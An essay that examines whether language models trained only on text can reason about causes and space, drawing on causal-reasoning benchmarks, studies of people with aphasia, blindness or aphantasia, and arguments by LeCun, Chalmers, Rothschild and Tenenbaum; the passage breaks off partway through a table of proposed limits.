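Recall is the least disputed of these abilities. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues studied what language models know about real-world causes. Lupyan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models learn causal links from text. Lampinen and colleagues see it as mostly a study of memorised causal structure, though they note Kıcıman's suggestion that such knowledge could provide starting assumptions for causal analysis. Both descriptions can be right, since a doctor who remembers that a drug causes drowsiness knows something useful about causes even if other people ran the trial.

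People also learn many causes from others. Nobody sees a virus pass from one passenger to another, yet most adults can infer how someone caught a cold. In *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness*, Hauptman and Bedny (2025) used functional MRI to study brain activity during such inferences. Twenty people read pairs of sentences. In one pair, a man sits near sneezing passengers and then has COVID. In another, a man drops his things on the subway and then has a shattered phone. Other pairs recombined these sentences so that there was no obvious causal link, such as a man dropping his things and then having COVID.

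Participants only had to spot occasional "magical" endings, such as someone growing a cucumber for a nose. They did not have to judge causes, so any causal inferences they made were part of ordinary reading.

Part of the precuneus was more active when people read about causes of illness than when they read the other pairs. This area near the back of the brain responds to words and pictures of people and animals. Causes of mechanical breakdown engaged an area involved in thinking about places. The language network was more active for the unconnected pairs, perhaps because they were harder to make sense of. In the main analyses, no brain area responded more to both kinds of causal pairs than to unconnected pairs.

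The extra work of inferring a cause therefore seems to draw more on areas that store knowledge about the subject than on the language network. This fits S.A.'s ability to pick the likely cause of a car crash after he had lost his grammar. But, as with Kean and colleagues' deduction problems, the comparison would miss any contribution the language network made equally to all the pairs. The study also concerns how people use causal knowledge, not how they acquired it. A person can learn about contagion from a sentence and later use that knowledge in a brain area outside the language network.

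### Reasoning about a structure that someone describes

A model that only recites facts should do badly on questions about invented systems. Corr2Cause is one of two early tests built on this idea. The model reads which variables correlate and judges whether a causal claim follows. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced the test with more than 200,000 items. Models trained on these items did well on similar ones, but *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) notes that they failed when only the variables' labels changed.

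The other test, CLadder, describes a causal structure, gives some probabilities and asks a yes-or-no question from one of Pearl's levels. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 got 52% right and GPT-4 got 62%, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 scored 63% on both associations and interventions, and 61% on counterfactuals. Its score hardly changed when the described causes contradicted common sense.

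Scores then rose quickly. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a text-trained model, scored 92% on 100 CLadder questions and OpenAI's o1 scored 89%. But *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that high CLadder scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning, so these results support the sufficiency claim less strongly than they seemed to.

They first examined the CLadder questions, many of which give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two probabilities almost always gives the right answer to these questions. That method would fail on the overheating machine, where the probabilities are 80% and 20% but the lamp has no effect. A random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, answered 87% of all CLadder questions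 correctly using superficial features of the wording and numbers.

When Clarke and colleagues then deleted the causal structure from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models dropped by at most about four percentage points. When they deleted probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made GPT-5.2 go from always right to almost always wrong.

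Four other text-trained models, which had probably seen little or no CLadder material, scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 16,000 examples, all four scored above 94%. The largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest, yet all four improved at about the same rate. If they had been learning to reason, we would expect the larger models to learn faster.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the leading models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of the data online. Their evidence that CLadder is a bad test is stronger than their evidence about what the models are doing. If the structure rarely affects the answer, a model that could use it would also do well without it. They also found that leading models scored between 49% and 52% on CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactuals. But the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79% there, so CounterBench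 has superficial patterns too, and the leading models were evidently not using the ones the forest used.

A better test includes questions where the right answer is that nobody can tell. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates new causal structures, turns them into stories and supplies data. In one story, farmers decide whether to irrigate based on a subsidy and on how easily water soaks into their soil. Irrigation increases erosion, while absorbent soil reduces it. Nobody measures how absorbent the soil is, so absorbency plays the same role as the unrecorded temperature in the factory.

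All twelve models could work out from the stories which variables affected which. They differed much more in judging whether the data and the causal structure were enough to calculate an effect. Their most common reasoning error was to say that the data and structure were enough when they were not, usually because of a variable like the subsidy. Because the subsidy influences erosion only through irrigation, it can help an analyst estimate irrigation's effect, but only with further assumptions, such as that the effect is the same on every field.

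On tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on an exam modelled on real studies and 90% on a harder one. The weakest model, Gemma 4 26B, scored 59% and 47%. The first exam had only about 34 such tasks, but Leban and colleagues ran both exams three times, and GPT-6 Astra's results were stable.

This evidence makes it hard to call GPT-6 Astra a parrot, because the structures were new and the stories often required rejecting a calculation that looked plausible but was invalid. Pearl's remark about prompting ChatGPT from scratch does not describe a model like this. However, the exams compared whole systems, so they did not isolate the effect of training on text.

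### Wet grass and human judgment

People make systematic errors about causes too. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than twenty models with 48 university students on problems in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. For instance, rain and a sprinkler can both make grass wet. If the grass is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained. If the sprinkler was on, rain is less likely because the sprinkler already explains the wet grass, an inference psychologists call explaining away.

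The researchers described each person's or model's judgments with a formula:

chance of the effect = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 if a cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something else produces the effect. Suppose rain and sprinkling each happen half the time, each has a strength of 0.8, and nothing else wets the grass. If the grass is wet and the sprinkler was off, it must have rained. If the grass is wet and the sprinkler was on, the chance that it rained is 0.96/(0.96 + 0.8), or about 55%. The chance of rain should therefore be about 45 percentage points lower when the sprinkler was on than when it was off.

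For the students, the difference was only about 10 points. Most of the models showed much stronger explaining away. Unlike most of the models, the students also tended to treat the presence of one cause as evidence for the other, even though the instructions described the causes as independent.

The students were not necessarily wrong about explaining away, though their other tendency is harder to defend. The problems did not say how often other things produce the effect. If we set b to 0.5 in the wet grass example, the chance of rain is 64% with the sprinkler off and 52% with it on, a 12-point difference that is close to the students' result. Dettki and colleagues found that people leave more room for unmentioned causes, while most models stick closely to the causes in the description. That makes models more consistent in puzzles but could lead to mistakes in real situations.

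Most models still followed the stated rules more strictly than the students when the variables had meaningless names such as "u8jzPde0Ig", so they were not just recalling facts about familiar causes. Irrelevant sentences made their judgments less consistent, though a chain of thought often helped. The models could apply a causal explanation to a new case, as the blind adults did when they worked out from an object's purpose how many colours it would have.

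### Discovering causes by experiment

A scientist who studies an unfamiliar system has no description of its structure. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a crystal whose temperature may affect its resonance frequency. A model could remember reading that it does, or it could heat the crystal and measure the frequency, but only the experiment works if nobody knows the answer yet.

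Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a system could learn to experiment just by studying other people's experiments. They trained a small network to imitate an expert who manipulated five variables, labelled A to E, to see how they were connected. The expert then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. The connections changed between episodes, but D never affected E in training, whereas in the test it had the strongest influence on E. The network found this link by running its own experiments and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy more closely than they matched strategies based on simple rules or correlations.

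That network was not a language model, so Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. They gave it a text game in which objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features secretly determined which object earned a reward. Chinchilla could change an object's features to find out which feature mattered. In the four worked examples it was given, the answer was always one of two features, such as colour or shape. It then had to discover that the answer was the third.

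Chinchilla succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. This is direct evidence that training on text can teach a model to use experiments to learn something new. But the game was very simple, with only three possible answers, and the researchers chose the examples that worked best on the two familiar features. They expect models that practise acting to develop more reliable strategies than those that only imitate.

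Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and models a harder problem in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. Certain objects turned on a machine, and participants could test any combination of four objects to find out which ones did. In some versions any one of the right objects was enough, while in others all of them had to be present. There were 16 possible sets of objects and two possible rules, which gives 32 hypotheses. A test that rules out half of the remaining hypotheses provides one bit of information, so five such tests would leave one hypothesis.

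The table shows how often participants found both the right objects and the right rule:

| | Any object is enough | All are needed | Images in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | – |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | Yes |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | No |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | No |

When all the objects are needed, testing them one at a time never turns the machine on, so finding the answer takes more tests. GPT-5 outperformed the average person here, using about ten tests when it succeeded, while people who succeeded used about eleven. The six best participants needed between eight and nine. DeepSeek's reasoning model never failed on the easier rule, so a text-trained model can discover an unfamiliar causal system by experiment. Its trouble with the harder rule may have little to do with the lack of images, because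 GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, also did much worse than GPT-5 (15 of 24).

In another part of the study, some participants could only watch the tests that someone else chose. On the harder rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who chose their own tests. Both groups saw the same results, so those who only watched made worse use of the same information. A model that learns from text about other people's experiments may have a similar disadvantage, but it can still choose its own tests later.

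Yang and colleagues used larger systems. Their models saw measurements of imaginary crystals, could change some properties of one crystal, and had to predict the frequency of another. They also had to say which properties affected which. The researchers scored this with F1, which combines precision (the share of claimed links that are real) and recall (the share of real links that the model found):

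F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from observations alone, but its F1 for the causal links was only 0.47. When it could also intervene, its F1 rose to 0.80, although its prediction accuracy fell to 80%. Pearl's distinction between observing and intervening explains much of this. The model could see the crystal's other properties, so it could use correlations to predict the frequency without knowing what caused what, but it needed to intervene to find the causes.

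The models often stopped too early. They left about half of the permitted interventions unused in both successful and failed attempts, and many of the failed attempts ended with a theory that contradicted the model's own data. Asking the models to check their theory once against the data raised accuracy from 48% to 60% in systems with four variables.

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compared models with a standard causal discovery algorithm when both could make only a few interventions. The algorithm's F1 for identifying causal links and their directions was 43%, against 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23% for GPT-5.4 and 24% for random guessing. The algorithm missed many links, but those it reported were usually correct, whereas the models reported too many. Deb and colleagues treat these results as a calibration of the test, partly because random guessing did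 so well, and they did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-5.4 was allowed to intervene, so the limits of passive observation cannot explain its score. It could get the information that observations lack, but it used that information badly. A better experimental strategy could fix this, and Chinchilla's success suggests that a model can learn at least simple strategies from text.

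## Which conclusions about machines follow from the human cases?

Arguments about AI often rely on evidence from people who lack mental images, sight or language. This evidence is usually sound, but it tends to support a narrower conclusion than people draw from it.

### From aphasia to language models

In November 2025 Benjamin Riley, founder of a venture called Cognitive Resonance, argued in The Verge that the AI industry confuses language with intelligence. He relied on Fedorenko and colleagues' brain scans and on patients who still reason well after losing their grammar, and added that babies explore and experiment before they can talk. Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* quotes his conclusion that "we have little reason to believe" better models of language will match human intelligence. Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent* presented this as the view that such models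 are "fundamentally incapable of being intelligent", which goes further than Riley did. His argument is roughly:

1. Human thinking is largely independent of language.
2. Language models are models of language.
3. So we have little reason to expect that better language models will be as intelligent as people.

The first premise counts against the claim that language is necessary, but the conclusion is that language isn't sufficient. Being able to get to work without a car doesn't show that a car couldn't get you there. Riley needs another premise to connect the two, such as that a system trained on language can learn to do only what the human language network does.

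Tenenbaum offers some support for that premise. He reports that even GPT-2, a small early language model, can predict how the brain's language areas respond to sentences and how much longer people take to read a surprising one. He distinguishes *formal* linguistic competence, knowing the rules of a language, from *functional* competence, which also requires reasoning and knowledge of the world. The small models did well on formal competence but badly on functional competence.

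Text can teach more than formal competence; if it couldn't, Riley would be right. DeepSeek's text-trained reasoning model worked out which objects turned on an unfamiliar machine by choosing its own tests, which required more than knowing grammar. People can also use brain areas outside the language network to reason with knowledge they got from words, such as how illnesses spread.

Riley grants that a machine might become intelligent in a different way from people, as chess programs did. He sees no obvious reason to expect this from text, because people know many things that are hard to put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. This is Browning and LeCun's argument, and the evidence from aphasia adds nothing to it. Riley also says that a language model without language would be left with nothing. A model with no language to train on would have had nothing to learn from, but once trained,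 Ramji and colleagues' models could work through problems using tokens that had no assigned meaning. In *The Larger Language Mistake*, rollofthedice2 also disputes Riley's inference from neuroscience to what language models can do.

Aphasia undermines one argument that language suffices for intelligence, which is that thinking is simply using language, so a machine that masters language has mastered thought. S.A. and G.S. had almost no grammar but could still find hidden rules. People who believe language suffices therefore need a different explanation of how a model could get from language to reasoning.

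### Why text might be a good teacher

In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) treats the development of AI as a huge experiment in cognitive science. He argues that its most important result is that only systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects. Systems that recognise faces or play Go perform superbly, but each in only one area. He calls language models a "possibility proof" that learning a language from large amounts of text can unlock major cognitive abilities.

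Rothschild claims that language makes some inferences much easier, though a mind could still make them without it. He accepts that this is compatible with Fedorenko and colleagues' view that no tested form of thought requires language.

He attributes this to compression. Fifteen seconds of low-quality video showing someone stealing your bicycle takes about 12 million bits to store. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200. The video also shows details such as the thief's clothes and the colour of the wall, but most of them are irrelevant to what happens next. A system that learns from video has to discover which details matter, whereas a system that learns from text gets details that writers have already selected.

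Rothschild's main example is weaker than his argument. He asked GPT-4o what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, and its answer was that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off. That is right if the roll is lying on its side, but a roll standing on its end would probably stay put. GPT-4o was also trained on images, so its answer can't prove what a model can learn from text alone. Text-only models such as DeepSeek's are better examples.

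The other half of Rothschild's argument, that systems without language don't reason generally, may only be true of current technology. He says a system trained on video without any language would prove him wrong if it could continue new videos in a way that showed a good grasp of causes, numbers and people's aims. So would a system that learned unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun says his company's video models can already spot impossible events. That would be progress towards Rothschild's test, but still far from passing it.

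Rothschild is cautious about applying his conclusion to people. Language models start with much less built-in structure than a human brain and learn from far more text than anyone could read. So their success shows that language can have this effect on a learner, but not how much of human reasoning came about this way.

### From missing images to missing sight

People with aphantasia might seem to show that text is enough for spatial reasoning:

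1. People with aphantasia have no mental images, but can reason about space.
2. Text-trained models have no images either.
3. So text-trained models can reason about space.

This argument uses "no images" in two senses. People with aphantasia lack the experience of picturing things, but they can see and move, and many probably have spatial imagery. A text-trained model has never seen anything, so we can't infer from the success of people with aphantasia where such a model would get its knowledge of shapes.

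Blindness is closer to the situation of a text-trained model, because people born blind have missed the visual input itself:

1. People born blind have never seen colours.
2. They can know how colours relate and which things are likely to be the same colour.
3. So a learner can know these things without seeing colours.
4. So a learner doesn't need grounding.

The third step follows from the first two, as long as it doesn't include knowing what red looks like. The fourth does not follow, because people born blind lack only one sense. A blind child learns by handling things that objects have surfaces, and that two objects can have the same shape but feel different. When sighted people mention colour, the child can understand it as another property of surfaces, one that sighted people can detect. A model trained only on text has no experience of surfaces to build on.

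Blind people also inherit a human brain. Rothschild cites considerable evidence that people's understanding of objects, agents and causes is partly innate, and points out that animals without language have some of this understanding too. A child who already expects the world to contain lasting objects can understand that bananas are yellow as a fact about one kind of object. Studies of blind people can't separate how much of their knowledge comes from language, from their other senses and from inheritance, because every participant has had all three.

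Language models can help separate what language teaches from what bodily experience and evolution contribute, because they have no bodies or evolved biology. The evidence that text alone can teach a good deal about how colours relate therefore comes from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 rather than from blind people.

In a sense, this knowledge of colour is still grounded, because blind people learn it from a community that can see. If nobody had ever seen colours, nobody would have written that bananas are yellow, and a model would have had nothing about colour to learn. An individual learner may therefore not need to perceive colour, as long as someone else has.

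### Could anything think without senses?

Chalmers examines a more general argument about grounding, which he finds in several critiques of language models:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers concentrates on the second premise. To show that it is false, he imagines a *pure thinker*, a being that can think but has never sensed anything and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar being, a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, so that he feels nothing. Avicenna thought this man would still know that he existed. The man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

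Chalmers starts by imagining a being that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and later proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what we can conceive is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise.

Chalmers then considers several possible reasons. Some philosophers and psychologists believe that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Others believe that all thought depends on a connection to the thinker's surroundings. That is plausible for "water", since what the word refers to depends on what is in the lakes and rivers around us, but again not for "two". Chalmers finds the same problem with theories that tie all thought to the body or to action, because the evidence supports them only for some thoughts. He accepts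 that a future discovery about the nature of thought could change this.

A being that could also read and write, but still had no other senses, could think about much more. Chalmers argues that if it received enough sentences about Barack Obama, it could think about him, because a chain of speakers and writers would connect its use of the name to the man. It could learn history and scientific laws in the same way.

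A pure thinker, meaning one without senses, would not fully understand "red" or "dancing". Chalmers suspects that it would also lack the part of our ordinary concept of space that comes from perception, although it could understand space mathematically. That mathematical understanding might be enough for the claim that language suffices for intelligence, since mathematicians reason well about four-dimensional shapes, which nobody has ever seen. Causation is less of a problem, because Chalmers thinks even a pure thinker without language could have the concept of a cause.

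Chalmers makes a good case that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thought. But he doesn't argue that language models actually think, and his argument can't show that training on text would produce something that does. Avicenna's floating man begins life with a fully developed mind, whereas a model has to learn everything it knows.

The same difficulty affects another of his claims, that images should give a powerful model no advantage on written questions if someone supplied all the same information as text. He is probably right, but nobody has written down most of what a camera records, so whether existing text contains enough information is a separate question.

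Chalmers cites a finding by the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and her colleagues that models trained on text about colours or spatial directions arranged those colours or directions internally in almost the same pattern as multimodal models did. This is evidence that existing text contains some basic spatial structure, although reasoning about a complicated layout requires much more than knowing that north is opposite south.

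### Helen Keller

The American writer Helen Keller is the closest human example to Chalmers's reader without senses. The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026) notes that people often cite her as evidence that language is the best path to machines as intelligent as humans.

Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. By her own account, she first understood that things have names when she was six, as her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other. Learning language transformed her life, but in this story she grasps the word's meaning by feeling what it refers to. Her education is good evidence that words can teach a person about things that are out of reach, provided they can already touch, taste, smell and move.

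People who are deafblind from birth are a stricter test, because they have no early memories of sights or sounds. But they rely on touch even more, since they can learn language only through touch, by feeling signs or letters with their hands.

No human could be a true equivalent of a text-trained model, because language has to reach a person through some sense, and that sense also provides other information about the world. If, as Chalmers expects, a person with no working senses from birth never learned to think, that would not be evidence against the claim that language alone suffices for intelligence, because such a person would never have received any language.

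### How much does a four-year-old see?

LeCun bases his case against text on how much information children receive through their eyes. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, describes his calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second. This gives:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour = 57.6 million seconds

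57.6 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The text used to train a large language model comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun says a person would need about 400,000 years to read it, which is about right at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. He concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level AI.

But on these figures, the child and the model have received about the same amount of data, so the model isn't short of it. LeCun's conclusion also requires that what children see contains important information that text lacks. He believes it does. According to The Next Web, he accepts that video is redundant but says it is rich in information about how the world works. He may be right, but the byte counts don't establish this, because data size is a poor measure of usefulness. In Rothschild's example of a stolen bicycle, the video takes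 about 60,000 times as much storage as the sentence, yet the sentence is a better way to learn that the bicycle is gone, though the video is better for learning how the thief broke the lock.

LeCun's own research also suggests that bytes of video and text are not interchangeable. In his published conversation with Manyika, LeCun said he was surprised by how well prediction worked for text, and learning from video had turned out to be much harder. A model can give a probability to every word that might come next, but not to every possible frame of a video. He gave Gamble the example of a pen balanced on someone's hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when the person lets go, but not in which direction.

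LeCun's solution is to train models to ignore such unpredictable details and make more abstract predictions. The sentence "the pen will fall" is similarly abstract because it leaves out the direction. LeCun and Rothschild therefore agree that a learner needs abstraction to make useful predictions, but they disagree about whether the abstractions in language preserve enough information about the physical world.

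Children born blind challenge the argument more directly. They receive none of the 10¹⁴ bytes that LeCun attributes to vision, yet they grow up able to reason about causes, objects and other people. Suppose that hearing, touch and the other senses together supply a tenth as much data as sight. A blind child would then have received about 10¹³ bytes by age four, and a sighted child about eleven times as much. If general intelligence depended on the amount of sensory data, we would expect blind children to be far behind in every kind of reasoning. Instead, blindness makes some specific tasks harder, such as judging the distances between sounds.

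LeCun doesn't discuss blind children in his conversation with Gamble, but he could reply that they learn about the physical world by touching things and moving around. This would fit his view that intelligence depends on predicting the consequences of one's actions, since a child who pushes a cup feels what happens. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the kind of data matters more than the amount. Chinchilla's success at simple experiments suggests that text can supply some data of the right kind.

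LeCun could also appeal to evolution. He told Manyika that human intelligence is specialised for what helped our species survive, so a blind child might inherit some of the knowledge that vision would otherwise provide. But sighted children would inherit it too, so a count of what a child sees in four years would leave out much of what the child has to work with. Comparing the child with a model on that basis would be misleading, because the model starts with much less.

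Blind children can become generally intelligent without the visual data in LeCun's calculation, so the calculation can't establish that a model needs that data.

### What brains have from the start

Tenenbaum's case that language is not enough rests mainly on inherited structure. He argues that brains build models of the world from the beginning and use them to choose actions, long before a child can speak. Mice do this too, with no language, very little data and brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. In people, language then makes these abilities far more powerful. AI companies work in the opposite order, starting with a simple method of learning patterns and hoping that an understanding of the world will emerge.

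Tenenbaum thinks language models can be brilliant at one task and poor at an easier one because they learn the wrong way round. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored as well as the top 0.1% of American high school students on a difficult mathematics contest but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the same contest but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. Both models have since been superseded, and these two examples don't show that the way the models learned caused the failures.

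He proposes using language models to translate between language and a separate system that reasons. In one experiment, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks on a table, such as tall red stacks near the middle and short mixed stacks at the edge. They judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model turned each description into a program that simulated the scene, and the researchers ran several versions to allow for details the description left open. The averaged results predicted people's judgments almost as well as an earlier system that worked from pictures.

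This shows that the combination works, but not that a language model needs it. The physics came from simulation software that people had written, so the experiment didn't test whether a model could learn the same physics from text. Tenenbaum compares the result with a study in which multimodal models did badly at judging whether towers of blocks were stable. But those models had to look at pictures of the towers, so they may have misjudged the layout rather than the physics, as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 seem to have done in the Rush Hour puzzles.

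Tenenbaum also measures success mainly by how closely a system matches human judgments. That makes sense for a theory of the human mind, but it can be a poor measure of reasoning. A model can differ from people because it makes fewer mistakes, as Dettki and colleagues found with causal problems.

Even if Tenenbaum is right about how human intelligence develops, there may be other ways to become intelligent. He doesn't claim otherwise. He describes the industry's approach as a bet worth making, and wants researchers to make other bets too.

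His more ambitious system reasons about team contests. For example, it might have to judge how strong Sam is, given that Val and Gale lost a race to Sam and Kay. The language model suggests relevant factors, such as each athlete's strength and effort, and writes a small program that connects them to the results. If the system is then told that another competitor, Avery, had a stomach virus, it can add illness to the program and recalculate. Its judgments were closer to people's than those of a language model that reasoned only in words.

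Here the program does the calculation, but the language model supplies the assumptions that illness weakens an athlete and that weaker athletes tend to lose, both of which it could have learned from text. If systems like this succeed more widely, they would support Tenenbaum's view that predicting words is a poor way to do all the reasoning. They would also be evidence that a model can learn from text much of the causal knowledge it needs for reasoning.

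## What do the human cases add to forecasts about text-trained models?

Critics have predicted that models trained on text would never learn certain things, and some of those predictions are now old enough to check. Evidence from people who lack mental images, sight or language can help explain why a model fails, and therefore whether more text, a different format or some practice is likely to help. We can't use it to predict when a model will pass a given test.

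### Checking old predictions

In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun gave an example of something he thought no model could learn from text. Everyone knows that if he pushes a table with an object on it, the object will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said. He concluded that even a future "GPT 5000" was "never going to learn about this".

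The prediction was wrong. A year later, GPT-4 could easily reason about such interactions, as former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024). GPT-4 was also trained on images, so its success doesn't show what text alone can teach. But a text-trained Qwen3 model did nearly as well as people on Guo and colleagues' written questions about how an observer or an object had moved.

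LeCun may well have been right that hardly anyone had written the rule down. But people complain that someone bumped the table and spilled the coffee, or tell each other to clear a table before moving it, and physics textbooks discuss blocks resting on carts. A model can infer the rule from such sentences, much as blind adults inferred that two stop signs are likely to be the same colour.

His exact question is no longer a good test, because transcripts of the interview contain the answer. A better test would change the details. The object may not move with the table if it is a marble, or if someone jerks the table suddenly.

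In their essay of 23 August 2022, Browning and LeCun described language models as "doomed to a shallow understanding that will never approximate the full-bodied thinking" of humans. They said this would hold for a system trained on language alone "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI* reported the argument at the time and agreed that such models produce intelligible text without understanding it.

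This prediction is harder to score, because nobody can wait that long and the essay doesn't define "shallow". But Browning and LeCun gave examples of how a model could talk about a skill without having it, and these can be tested one skill at a time. They said a model could explain long division without being able to do it, and could say which words are offensive and then use them. They also said users could trick a model by contradicting themselves every few minutes, because it would accept each new view as consistent with the last.

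Another old dispute is a cleaner test of learning from text alone, because neither of the two models involved had seen images. The psychologist Gary Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 got wrong, including one about counting trophies on a table, as evidence that learning from large amounts of language was not enough. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the same questions, word for word, to an advanced version of GPT-3. He also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand.

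In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had correctly shown that the newer model did better. But Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis could still find questions that broke the new models. Marcus asked what it means that they can do this, and that later models improve on the same failures. Both questions are useful for forecasting, because a single failure is weak evidence about future models, but a type of failure that persists through several generations may reflect a lasting limit.

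### What models can do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found by working with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely related to how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

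The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

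People contributed a great deal to the Riemann proof. It took months of repeated work with Claude, guided by an expert, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. But according to the same report, OpenAI released 377 results in October, and most of them came from a single prompt.

Browning and LeCun compared language models to students who repeat jargon they don't understand. A student like that could not write a long proof that Lean would accept, because Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step. "Shallow" is therefore no longer a good description of what these systems can do, at least in mathematics.

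But mathematics is unusually well suited to learning from text. The problem, the reasoning and the answer can all be written in symbols, and a proof checker can verify a model's attempts. Proving a theorem in number theory is therefore weak evidence that a model understands irregular shapes or complicated mechanisms, Browning and LeCun's main examples of what language leaves out.

The Remote Labor Index covers more ordinary work. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The model still fell short on most projects, but the success rate had risen more than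 sixteenfold in thirteen months, so the initial 2.5% was not a permanent limit.

### Why this doesn't confirm the sufficiency claim

Claude Fable 5.2 was not trained on text alone, and Anthropic lists vision among the abilities it improved in the model. Developers also train leading models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Many of these models can also use tools, such as programs that check proofs. If one of them does something that critics said a model could never learn from text, it may have learned to do so from images or practice, or a tool may have done part of the work.

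These successes therefore don't confirm that language alone is enough, or refute Browning and LeCun's claim about systems trained on language alone. LeCun has also made a broader prediction, saying on the Big Technology Podcast that there is "absolutely no way" to reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models. The successes do count against broader predictions like this one, but only to the extent that scaling produced them.

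How much the images matter probably depends on the task. They are unlikely to have helped much with a proof about prime numbers, though practice with a proof checker may have helped a lot. A text-trained model can get such practice without seeing any images, but if it needed the practice to succeed, reading alone would not have been enough.

When a multimodal model fails at a task, a lack of images in training cannot be the whole explanation. For example, the text-trained and multimodal versions of Qwen3 both scored only slightly above chance on mental rotation.

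Among models trained only on text, DeepSeek's have some of the best results on spatial and causal reasoning tasks, such as drawing shapes using text and working out which objects activate an unfamiliar machine. But these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and were given smaller tests, so we can't compare their results directly.

A direct comparison would require training a second model as large as Claude Fable 5.2, with the same practice and tools but no images. That would be very expensive, and a company that wants a useful product has little reason to leave images out. The sufficiency claim may therefore never be properly tested at the largest scale. Smaller matched pairs, like the Qwen models, are a more realistic source of evidence.

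### Four kinds of limit

A language model might be unable to do a task for several reasons. The information may be missing from text, or learning it may take a great deal of text. The model may have learned enough but reason in an unsuitable format. Or it may need to act and observe the results. These explanations lead to different forecasts, and the human cases help tell them apart.

| Proposed limit | Human case | What it predicts | What would count against it |
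|---|---|---|---|
| The information is absent from text | People born blind often don't know the colours of animals, which sighted people rarely mention | More text of the same kind will not help, but images will | Text-trained models keep improving as they get more text |
| The information is in text but costly to learn | Some blind adults know how colours relate to one another, while others who have also heard colour words all their lives do not | More text and larger models will help, and images will give the same result with less data | Scores level off far below people's despite much more text, or adding images saves no data |
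| Sentences are a poor format for the task | People with aphantasia rotate shapes accurately without conscious images, and probably often without words | The same model will do much better with coordinates, a program or an internal code | Changing the format makes no difference |
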